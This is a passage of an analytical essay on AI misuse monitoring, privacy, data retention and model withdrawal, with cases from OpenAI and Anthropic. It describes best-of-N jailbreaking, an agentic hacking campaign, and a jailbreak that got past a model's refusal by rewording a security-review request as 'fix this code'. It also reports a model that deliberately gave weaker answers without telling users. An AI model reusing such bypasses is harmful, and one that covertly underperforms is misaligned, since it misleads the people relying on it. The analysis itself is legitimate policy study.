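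OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the same six months, covering 126,226 pieces of content. This is more than eight times Anthropic's figure, but it doesn't show that abuse is more common on ChatGPT, which may have more users uploading images. The total is also not a count of offenders or victims, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image, and it includes follow-up reports.

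OpenAI doesn't publish totals for bans and appeals comparable to Anthropic's, but it does release enforcement data for the European Union under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company files warnings under "suspension", and a single piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. Counting every suspension as a lost account would therefore overestimate how many people OpenAI banned.

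### What 832 banned accounts were doing

In Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They picked accounts for which Anthropic had enough information to work out what the user was doing, so the sample wasn't random.

For each account, the researchers summarized the activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. This gave 13,873 observations. They then scored each user from 0 to 100 by adding points for how threatening the user was, how much Claude contributed and how serious the actual or possible effects were. They added these factors because multiplying them, as security analysts often do, would give a score of zero to a user who had written working malware but not yet attacked anyone. The drawback is that the score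 measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

Most of the users wanted help preparing an attack. Malware development appeared in 560 of the 832 accounts. Only 54 used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. Those 54 averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts.

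The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making attackers more dangerous, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Technical skill made surprisingly little difference to how widely people used the model. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

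The study is good evidence that attackers use a closed model for serious work and that its provider can find some of them. But it is a poor guide to attackers in general, because it omits anyone who avoided detection and banned users who left too little information to classify. Anthropic also judged how much its own model had helped, and there was no comparison group of attackers working without Claude. Even if the rise in risk scores is real, it is therefore little evidence of how many more break-ins AI caused.

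### Harm before the ban and after it

A ban can only prevent future misuse. Half of the accounts in Anthropic's study had used Claude for 16 or more techniques, which suggests that many got considerable help before they were banned. The user with the maximum score of 100 ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The attacker connected Claude Code to hacking tools so that Claude Code could carry out many steps of an attack without a person directing each one. Before losing access, the attacker broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru and colleagues don't estimate the damage from this campaign or the other accounts.

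Banning accounts sometimes prevents little damage. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of Russian accounts that were promoting a supposed research institute and its "sovereignty" index, which flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate operation that seems to have reached relatively few people.

It is also hard to know what banned users do next. The study of 832 accounts doesn't follow the people behind them to other models after the bans. Some misuse clearly doesn't depend on a single chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations,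 so the work was apparently going on without ChatGPT's help in planning it. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that several accounts banned in the same round had combined ChatGPT with other tools, such as social media accounts, to impersonate law firms and US officials.

Losing an account can slow an attacker down, particularly one who has built an operation around a single model. Anthropic also passes technical traces from the attacks it investigates to partners in government and industry, who can use them to look for the same attacker elsewhere. An attacker who runs a downloaded model has no account to investigate or close.

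### Users who may hurt themselves

Monitoring can also protect the user. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators used to look for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not for signs of psychological distress.

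Detection is easier here than in the earlier example because the problem is more common. Among a million users, 1,500 would show these signs. The same imaginary classifier would find 1,350 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so most of its alarms would be correct. A false alarm also does less harm if it only shows a novelist a helpline number.

ChatGPT usually encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust, and shows crisis services for the user's area. In the most serious cases it directs people to emergency help. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's and OpenAI's systems and reviewers find signs of acute distress, the company may alert the parent without sharing the conversation. In April 2026 it announced a similar option for adults, who would choose someone in advance for it to notify.

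These measures don't always work. In October 2025, according to Briefly, OpenAI acknowledged that its models failed to direct people to help 9 percent of the time. The company has also said that the safeguards can weaken during long conversations, Gizmodo reported, and a person in crisis may well talk for hours. OpenAI later measured a 39 percent improvement in safe responses on suicide and self-harm cases when one of its models could use the safety summaries. It tested only what the model wrote, so the result doesn't show how many people called a helpline or felt better.

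A model on a laptop can also suggest a helpline if its developer trained it to. But there are no staff to notice that the same person has come back every night for a week, or to contact a parent.

### When to call the police

The hardest decisions concern users who may hurt someone else. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for content involving gun violence. Employees reviewed the conversations and the company banned the account, but it didn't tell the police. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people, six of them at a school, and injured around two dozen others.

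OpenAI explained its decision to the Canadian government two weeks later. O'Leary (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. The attacker had since opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the attacker's name. By the time of the letter, the company had already loosened its criteria so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a weapon and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the first account under the new rules.

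Victims and their families dispute this version. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes complaints alleging that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that executives responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did apologize to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Michigan Public, 2026).

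Both sides agree that the detector worked. It flagged the attacker's account eight months before the shooting, and a person read the conversations. The ban that followed did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT, and OpenAI's staff could no longer watch the first account. Nobody can know whether a police visit in June would have prevented the shooting, but the police never had the chance to decide whether to make one.

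A lower threshold for referrals can also harm people. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by the law firm that represents the families, relays OpenAI's argument that frequent referrals could distress young people when officers arrive unannounced. The base-rate problem is also worse here than for ordinary misuse, because far more people write about killing than attempt it.

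OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company didn't disclose how many led to arrests or charges, or how the number compared with earlier quarters. Park Ji-eun (2026), in the South Korean news site iNews24, describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT in detail how he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI, the police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. In Brazil, a farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI reported conversations in which he allegedly discussed killing his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

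Anthropic also makes such reports. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two in six weeks and criticizes the company for not publishing a threshold for them. A user who wants to talk through a violent fantasy, perhaps to avoid acting on it, can't tell in advance what would lead to a police visit.

### What lawful users lose

Cloud providers withhold answers from far more people than they ban. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, including how the attackers got their weapons. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even when the information is available elsewhere online. A historian or a school security consultant will therefore get the same reduced answer as someone who admires the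 attackers. OpenAI is also working on stricter limits for users its software classifies as under 18, so adults misclassified as minors will lose some answers too.

Computer security has the same difficulty, because defenders test their own networks with the methods that attackers use. Anthropic's most capable models automatically block some requests, such as those for ransomware. The company also runs a verification program that lets approved defenders continue work that could serve either side. This is fairer than refusing everyone, but a security researcher still has to identify herself to Anthropic and wait for approval before doing such work, even when it is legal. She wouldn't need approval to use a model on her own computer.

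Wrongful bans are rarer but more harmful. Someone who relies on Claude Code for a living could lose their main tool in the middle of a project, and winning an appeal later would not undo a missed deadline. Users may not learn what they are accused of. OpenAI's moderation policy, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026), provides for appeals but states only that the company "may" give details and reasons, which makes its power to ban users arbitrary in Pettit's sense.

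Outsiders can't easily check how well OpenAI uses its discretion. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to including the number of bans or the error rate of its age predictions. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". He wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. That would take some discretion away from providers, but it wouldn't help the historian or let the programmer whose account was closed appeal to someone outside the company.

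## Privacy and who can read what a user types

To look for misuse, a provider needs a readable copy of what its users type, and it often keeps that copy for weeks. Other people may then want it, including the police, lawyers in an unrelated lawsuit and thieves. A user's exposure depends on how many copies exist, how long they are kept and who can get access to them.

### The copies a cloud conversation leaves

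Suppose the woman with low ferritin uploads her lab report to ChatGPT and asks about it. Her internet provider can't read the encrypted text, but it can see that she has connected to OpenAI. When business customers send requests to OpenAI's dedicated US or European addresses, the network company Cloudflare decrypts them for OpenAI, so a second firm handles the readable text.

The text then sits in a server's memory while the model works on it. The server may also save some intermediate results so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation when the user asks a follow-up. OpenAI's terms for developers who connect their own software to its models let it keep these results, encrypted, for up to 24 hours. That applies even to customers with "zero data retention", under which the provider otherwise discards each request once it has answered.

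OpenAI logs developers' requests to spot abuse, and the log may hold the prompt, the reply and the scores that classifiers gave them. ChatGPT may also save an uploaded file, such as a lab report, separately from the conversation. In that case, according to OpenAI, deleting the chat doesn't delete the file.

A provider may keep a conversation much longer if a classifier flags it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a limit of 30 days for removing a chat the user has deleted, but up to two years for one that its systems flag as breaking the rules, and up to seven years for the classifier's scores. Many flagged conversations can be harmless, so the company might keep a novelist's murder scene for up to two years.

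Copies kept for training can last even longer. If a Claude user allows it, Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years with the user's identity removed. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but can't remove it from a model that Anthropic has already trained. Google has people review some conversations with its Gemini assistant. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them, keeps them for up to three years, and does not delete them when the user clears their history. Reviewers may still be able to identify the user if the chat includes something like a lab report with their name on it.

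Rating an answer can create a stored copy of the conversation. When a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic keeps the conversation for five years. When a Gemini user sends feedback with chat history turned off, Google also receives up to 24 hours of recent chats, which it may keep for three years.

### Terms for consumers and businesses

Someone with a work account may have no say in any of this. According to Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off*, the employer's administrator decides whether to shorten the history, lengthen it or turn it off. Businesses that buy direct access to a model can get stricter privacy terms, though Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* applies the same two- and seven-year limits to their flagged chats.

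| Service | Usual retention | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats, which last up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, developers | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Zero retention, if OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic, consumers | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Refusing training, which avoids the five-year copy |
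| Anthropic, developers | Up to 30 days | Zero retention by agreement, with limits for the most capable models |
| Google, consumers | 18 months | Three months, or 72 hours with history off |
| Google, work accounts | 18 months | Three months or no history, if the administrator chooses |

All three companies make exceptions for legal duties and security. None of these consumer services offers zero retention, so the shortest retention period a consumer can get is Google's 72 hours. Even under a zero-retention contract, OpenAI keeps an uploaded image for human review if its classifier flags the image as possible child abuse.

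### Why Anthropic wanted to keep data for 30 days

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Businesses that wanted to use them had to let Anthropic or their cloud company keep prompts and replies for 30 days. The change did not affect consumers, because Anthropic already kept their chats.

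Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule with attacks that are only visible across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If the safeguards stop 99 percent of the versions, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. A system that checks each request and keeps no record can't connect the 300 attempts. A month of stored data would let it trace them to the same attacker. The company could catch this crude attack by counting refusals on each account, without storing any text, but a count wouldn't reveal a hacking campaign divided into innocent-looking tasks and spread over fifty accounts.

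Anthropic promised that its staff couldn't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in some cases, such as after an automatic flag, and a log that the reviewers couldn't alter would record each access. This wasn't enough for many banks, hospitals and law firms, which have their own rules about who may see their records. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes Anthropic's risk report, in which the company had predicted that the policy "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could damage its business if competitors didn't follow.

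OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published in August, announced a system that looks for patterns across requests while the customer stores the data or holds the encryption keys. If the software finds something, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the problem, but its staff can't read the conversation. Two weeks later, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic was backing away from the requirement after businesses objected.

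Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists terms for models up to November's Fable 5.2, makes 30-day data retention the default. Eligible businesses can temporarily have zero retention for their own internal work until a replacement for this arrangement is ready. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the replacement will keep monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and send automatic warnings to the customer's security team, so Anthropic's staff won't need to read anything.

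This should work well against a thief who has stolen an employee's password, since the employer wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. It is weaker if the customer is the attacker, because the warning then goes to the attacker. Both companies can still act on what their automatic systems find, and OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers and have people read their flagged requests. Neither company has shown how much misuse it would miss by giving up the 30 days of stored data. Anthropic mentions "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse in its announcement but doesn't say how many attacks it found only through stored data.

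The dispute shows that monitoring and privacy conflict less than Anthropic's original rule implied, because a provider can look for patterns without letting its employees read everything. But Anthropic developed its system with more than 100 large customers, including some of the biggest US banks, whose business it wanted to keep. The woman with the blood test has no such leverage, and neither company has offered these arrangements to ordinary consumers.

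### When governments ask

Governments can demand information a provider holds. For US requests, OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent before handing over conversations. A subpoena, which usually doesn't need a judge's approval, can be enough for "non-content" data such as a name, email address or payment record. In an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury, the company may disclose data without either.

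| Requests received | Conversations | Other account data | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January to June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

OpenAI received about eleven times as many demands for conversations in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2024. In the second half of 2025, it complied with 62 of the 75 it received and disclosed conversations from 84 accounts. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that autumn, so this affected roughly one in ten million. Anthropic complied with both demands it received for conversations, which covered eight accounts, and with 7 of the 20 demands for other data. It also received seven requests to preserve data while an agency obtained the legal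 papers to demand it.

These totals leave out US national security demands, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249, and Anthropic's for the whole of 2024 was 0 to 99. The average risk of one in ten million is also a poor estimate of the risk to an activist whom the police already suspect.

Providers can also give information to the authorities without a demand, as OpenAI did with the Florida man who described killing his former girlfriend. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, quotes a clause in OpenAI's privacy policy that allows the company to share personal data with "government authorities, industry peers, or other third parties" in compliance with the law.

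In 2026, Anthropic seems to have loosened its rules for sharing consumers' information and conversations with the police. According to a brief summary, *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts*, the company replaced a requirement for a formal subpoena with a "good faith belief" standard. The summary doesn't give the full clause, so it's unclear what Anthropic must believe before it discloses anything. A good-faith belief that someone is about to die would justify far fewer disclosures than a belief that the police would find a chat useful.

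The same summary describes identity checks that began on July 8. If Anthropic suspects abuse or thinks a user is too young, it can ask for a photo ID and a selfie through an outside company, Persona. This makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name, but it also means that a demand for account data could reveal a verified legal identity where before it might have revealed only a throwaway email address. Neither change applies to business customers.

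### The New York Times lawsuit

A user's chats can also become evidence in a lawsuit that has nothing to do with the user. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would normally have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered free and paid consumer accounts and most developers. It didn't affect ChatGPT's large business and university customers, or anyone with zero retention, since OpenAI didn't store their requests in the first place.

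Many users hadn't realized this could happen. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* quotes a post, viewed more than a million times, by a user who was amazed to learn that "deleted" chats were being stored for a judge. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025. A month later, it still held some data from April to September because the Times was still demanding it. The company said only a small legal and security team could open these records.

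The newspapers' lawyers obtained a different set of conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. OpenAI had offered to produce only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. He rejected OpenAI's privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March another judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more output logs, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

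Removing personal details protected the users but led to another dispute. Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the newspapers complained OpenAI had blacked out so much of the 20 million chats that they were unusable. They also alleged that it already had about 78 million anonymized conversations for its own research. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that in July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and hiding its search tools. By November the two sides were waiting for a ruling on the copyright question itself, according to Rijo's (2026) *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

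None of the users in that sample had done anything to attract attention. In a more personal lawsuit, such as a divorce, someone could request one user's chats. OpenAI (2026) has a procedure for such civil requests and promises to notify the user first where it legally can. A spouse's lawyer can also demand files from a laptop, but that demand goes to the person who wrote them, who knows about it and can object.

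### Employees and thieves

Google warns Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Users mostly have to trust that employees follow the rules. Olejnik points out in *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk* that assurances about this are hard to verify, and that a small service may pass requests through several other services without the customer knowing.

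Providers' mistakes sometimes expose users' chats to outsiders. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, some with users' chats in readable form. A provider can hire better security staff than almost any of its customers can, but its mistakes can expose many people at once. It can limit what a thief could take by deleting chats quickly.

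### What can leak from a laptop

A local program usually saves a user's question about ferritin and the model's answer in a history file on the laptop. The model's weights are only numbers and can't send that file anywhere, but other software on the machine can, so running the model locally doesn't guarantee that the conversation stays on the laptop.

The program may send its maker telemetry, which is data about crashes and how people use it. Telemetry need not include the text of a chat, but a user would have to check the program's settings or network traffic to be sure. A backup service may copy the history file to a cloud account. If the model can search the web, it might send a query such as "low ferritin heavy periods" to a search engine, whose operator could then tell roughly what the user asked. Turning off the wifi prevents all of this while it's off, but a backup program will upload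 the file when the connection returns.

Some people accidentally open their model to strangers. Ollama, a popular program for running models, works as a server that by default accepts requests only from programs on the same computer. Someone who wants to use the model from their phone may change that setting to accept requests from any address. If the computer is also reachable from the internet, anyone who finds it can use the model, because Ollama doesn't require a password.

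In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. About 23,000 of them accounted for most of the observations, so many of the others were probably online only briefly. Nearly half of the servers could use tools, such as running code or fetching web pages, which an intruder could also use. The survey counted servers that accepted requests from strangers, but it didn't measure how many conversations leaked. Chat history is often kept in a separate program that an intruder can't reach through the model.

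Malware is a more direct threat. A program that records keystrokes or takes screenshots captures a question whether the model is on the laptop or in a data center. Malware that copies files will find a chat history stored on the laptop, and it may also find the saved login for a cloud account. Finally, if the disk isn't encrypted, a thief or police officer who takes the laptop can read the stored history without a password.

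### A dissident planning a protest

Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who needs AI to help plan the next day's protest. He argues that if she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the authorities might get her plans from the company, or a spy might steal them. With an open-weight model on her own computer, he says, she can work "with no fear of any information being leaked". Gladstein has spent two years helping activists use AI at the Human Rights Foundation. He also notes that paid services generally require a card from a trustworthy bank, which many people under authoritarian rule don't have.

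Gladstein is right about the company. A user would have no control over its copy of her plans, and she would have to guess which governments it might obey. Gladstein cites OpenAI's transparency reports as evidence that companies comply with governments, but their half-yearly totals don't show which countries made the requests. An Iranian court would have little power over an American company, compared with a government that could shut the company out of a large market.

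But the police may also seize her laptop, and a local model's history would be on it, possibly with the names of everyone she planned to meet. A temporary chat in the cloud might leave less on the machine. She can avoid much of this danger by encrypting the disk, turning off the history and shutting the laptop down when she finishes, unless the police force her to give up her password. So a local model protects her best if she also knows how to protect the laptop. Gladstein's story ends with her getting the word out before dawn. To do that she has to contact other people, and an informer in the group chat could give away the plan wherever she wrote it.

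She may not have a suitable computer either. Olejnik suggests a machine with at least 64 gigabytes of memory, far more than most laptops have. Gladstein himself says that local AI is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone can't run the assistants activists need. A weaker offline model is still the safer choice for the part of the plan that could get someone arrested. She could use a cloud service for tasks like translating a public leaflet.

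No police force is looking for the woman with the blood test. Suppose she also knows nothing about security. A well-made local program with its default settings would keep her question from a cloud provider, its contractors and any court that wanted a random sample of chats. It wouldn't protect her from malware on an old laptop or from a relative who uses the same computer. She is also more likely than an expert to follow an online guide to opening the local server to her phone. If she uses ChatGPT, professionals protect OpenAI's servers, but a relative who knows her password can read her history from anywhere. The local program is more private for her if she leaves its settings alone and keeps the laptop up to date, but the benefit is modest because the chance that anyone will look for her ferritin question at OpenAI is very small.

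### Whether people hold back

The possibility of being watched could change what people are willing to ask, even if nobody ever reads their messages. The best-known evidence comes from studies of what people did online after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US government surveillance in June 2013. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after the news broke. Views fell by 20 percent or more, depending on the analysis. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people also became less likely to search Google for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

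Both studies measured what people did, which is better evidence than asking them whether they worry about surveillance. But other events can also change what people read, and neither study could show what people were thinking. Both also concerned fear of a government after months of alarming headlines. Someone with a question about ferritin might not care that a company keeps a copy of it, and the 300 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT every week evidently find the risk acceptable. That figure doesn't measure how many others kept a question about HIV, an abortion or a violent husband to themselves.

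If people do hold back from chatbots, their beliefs about their privacy matter as much as their actual privacy. The ChatGPT users who were shocked by the preservation order had presumably typed freely because they thought deleting a chat erased it. People might ask a local model questions they would never send to a company, but only if they understand that it runs on their own machine and trust the program around it.

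## Changing or withdrawing a model after release

A cloud provider can change or withdraw a model for all its users at once. This lets the provider repair a dangerous flaw within hours, but customers can lose a tool they depend on just as quickly, and sometimes someone other than the provider makes the decision.

### What a provider can change

A provider can alter a model's behavior without retraining it by rewriting the hidden instructions that its software adds to each request, tightening a content filter, giving the model less computing time, or sending some requests to a cheaper model. It can also replace the weights and keep the old name. Developers who pay for direct access can often request a dated version with fixed weights, but the provider can still change the filters around it.

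In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and praise bad ideas. OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings. It restored the earlier version within days, and every user got the fix without doing anything. But users had also received the flattering version without asking for it, and some could have acted on its praise before OpenAI reversed the update.

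Some changes are hard for users to notice. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately weaker answers about how to build powerful AI models, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Foxxe Labs' *Anthropic's Fable 5 Shut Down by US Government* reports that the model didn't tell these users its answers were weaker, and that Anthropic expected this to affect 0.03 percent of traffic. That share is small, but a secretly worse answer can do more damage than a refusal, because a researcher may conclude that their own idea doesn't work instead of trying another model.

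The developer of an open-weight model can remove the file from its website and publish a corrected one. But it can't change or delete copies that people have already downloaded, and other sites may keep offering the old file.

| Action | Closed model in the cloud | Weights that people have downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a flaw | The fix reaches every user at once | The fix reaches only those who install it |
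| Change behavior | The provider can do it without telling anyone | Only the person with the copy can do it |
| Retire a version | The version stops working for everyone | Existing copies keep working |
| Exclude a country | The provider can block most users there | The developer can forbid use but can't prevent it |
| Switch the model off | This takes hours | Nobody can do it |

### The retirement of GPT-4o

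In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Some users protested that they had lost a writing partner whose style they knew, and others that they had lost a friend. OpenAI gave the model back to paying subscribers within a week. On January 29, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT for good on February 13. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT has so many users that this could mean hundreds of thousands of people. They had two weeks to find a replacement, and no other company could offer them the same model because OpenAI had never published the weights.

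OpenAI had some good reasons to retire GPT-4o. Old models take up processors that could run newer ones, and families had sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged delusions and suicide. The model may have been harming some of the people most attached to it. But OpenAI mainly cited low use when it explained the decision, and a user who had found the model helpful for a year couldn't ask for an exception.

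### Exclusion by country and ownership

Providers also exclude people because of where they are or who owns their employer. OpenAI began blocking developers' traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies that are more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate. It argued that governments could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services. A programmer at a Chinese-owned company in Singapore could lose access to Claude at work because of her employer's shareholders and have no way to restore it herself.

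Developers can write similar rules into the license for an open-weight model. Meta's license for Llama 4 withheld rights from people and companies based in the European Union, but the downloaded file still runs there.

A cloud provider can estimate a user's location from a network address, phone number or bank card, although users can disguise all three. Nationality is much harder to check, because a Canadian living in Seattle connects from the same kind of network address as her neighbors. In June 2026, an order about foreigners led to a shutdown for all users because of this difficulty.

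### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected organizations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which both invests in and competes with Anthropic, soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to the policy institute CEPA, they took open-source code with known security flaws, added new code with deliberate flaws, and asked the model to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

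Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took these findings to the Treasury secretary. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before it gave either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) gives the deadline as roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality that fast, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

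The letter cited the risk of foreign military intelligence services using the models, but it didn't explain what those services could do with them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's. Sacks called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides and said the jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) made a cyber weapon operable. He also said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

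Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic disputes that the government ever genuinely asked for its cooperation. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, the company called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws it exposed minor and already known. It argued that no provider can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over findings like this one would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

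On June 26 the Commerce Department let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Some accounts date its return to June 30, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes clear that June 30 was the day the controls ended.

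In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or if "circumstances change".

### What the shutdown prevented

The switch itself worked. Within hours of the letter, nobody outside Anthropic could use the jailbreak on Fable 5, including people the company had never identified as attackers. An account ban, by contrast, removes one known user and leaves the method available to everyone else.

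How much harm the shutdown prevented depends on what the attackers could use instead. If criminals would carry out 100 break-ins a month with Fable 5 and 95 with the best alternative, an 18-day shutdown would prevent only 3 (5 × 18/30). If the alternative were good enough for only 20 break-ins a month, the same shutdown would prevent 48. Recalling a model therefore becomes less useful as other models catch up with it.

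The published evidence suggests that the June shutdown was closer to the first case. Anthropic ran the same tests on other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on Friday night could therefore have continued with a downloaded copy of Kimi.

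Anthropic had strong reasons to play down the flaw. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) points out that the company was approaching a possible stock-market listing and had built its reputation on safety. It therefore had an interest in treating the problem as common to all advanced models. But some outsiders agreed with the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, and security expert Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic showed the Amazon paper, concluded that the controls harmed US cybersecurity.

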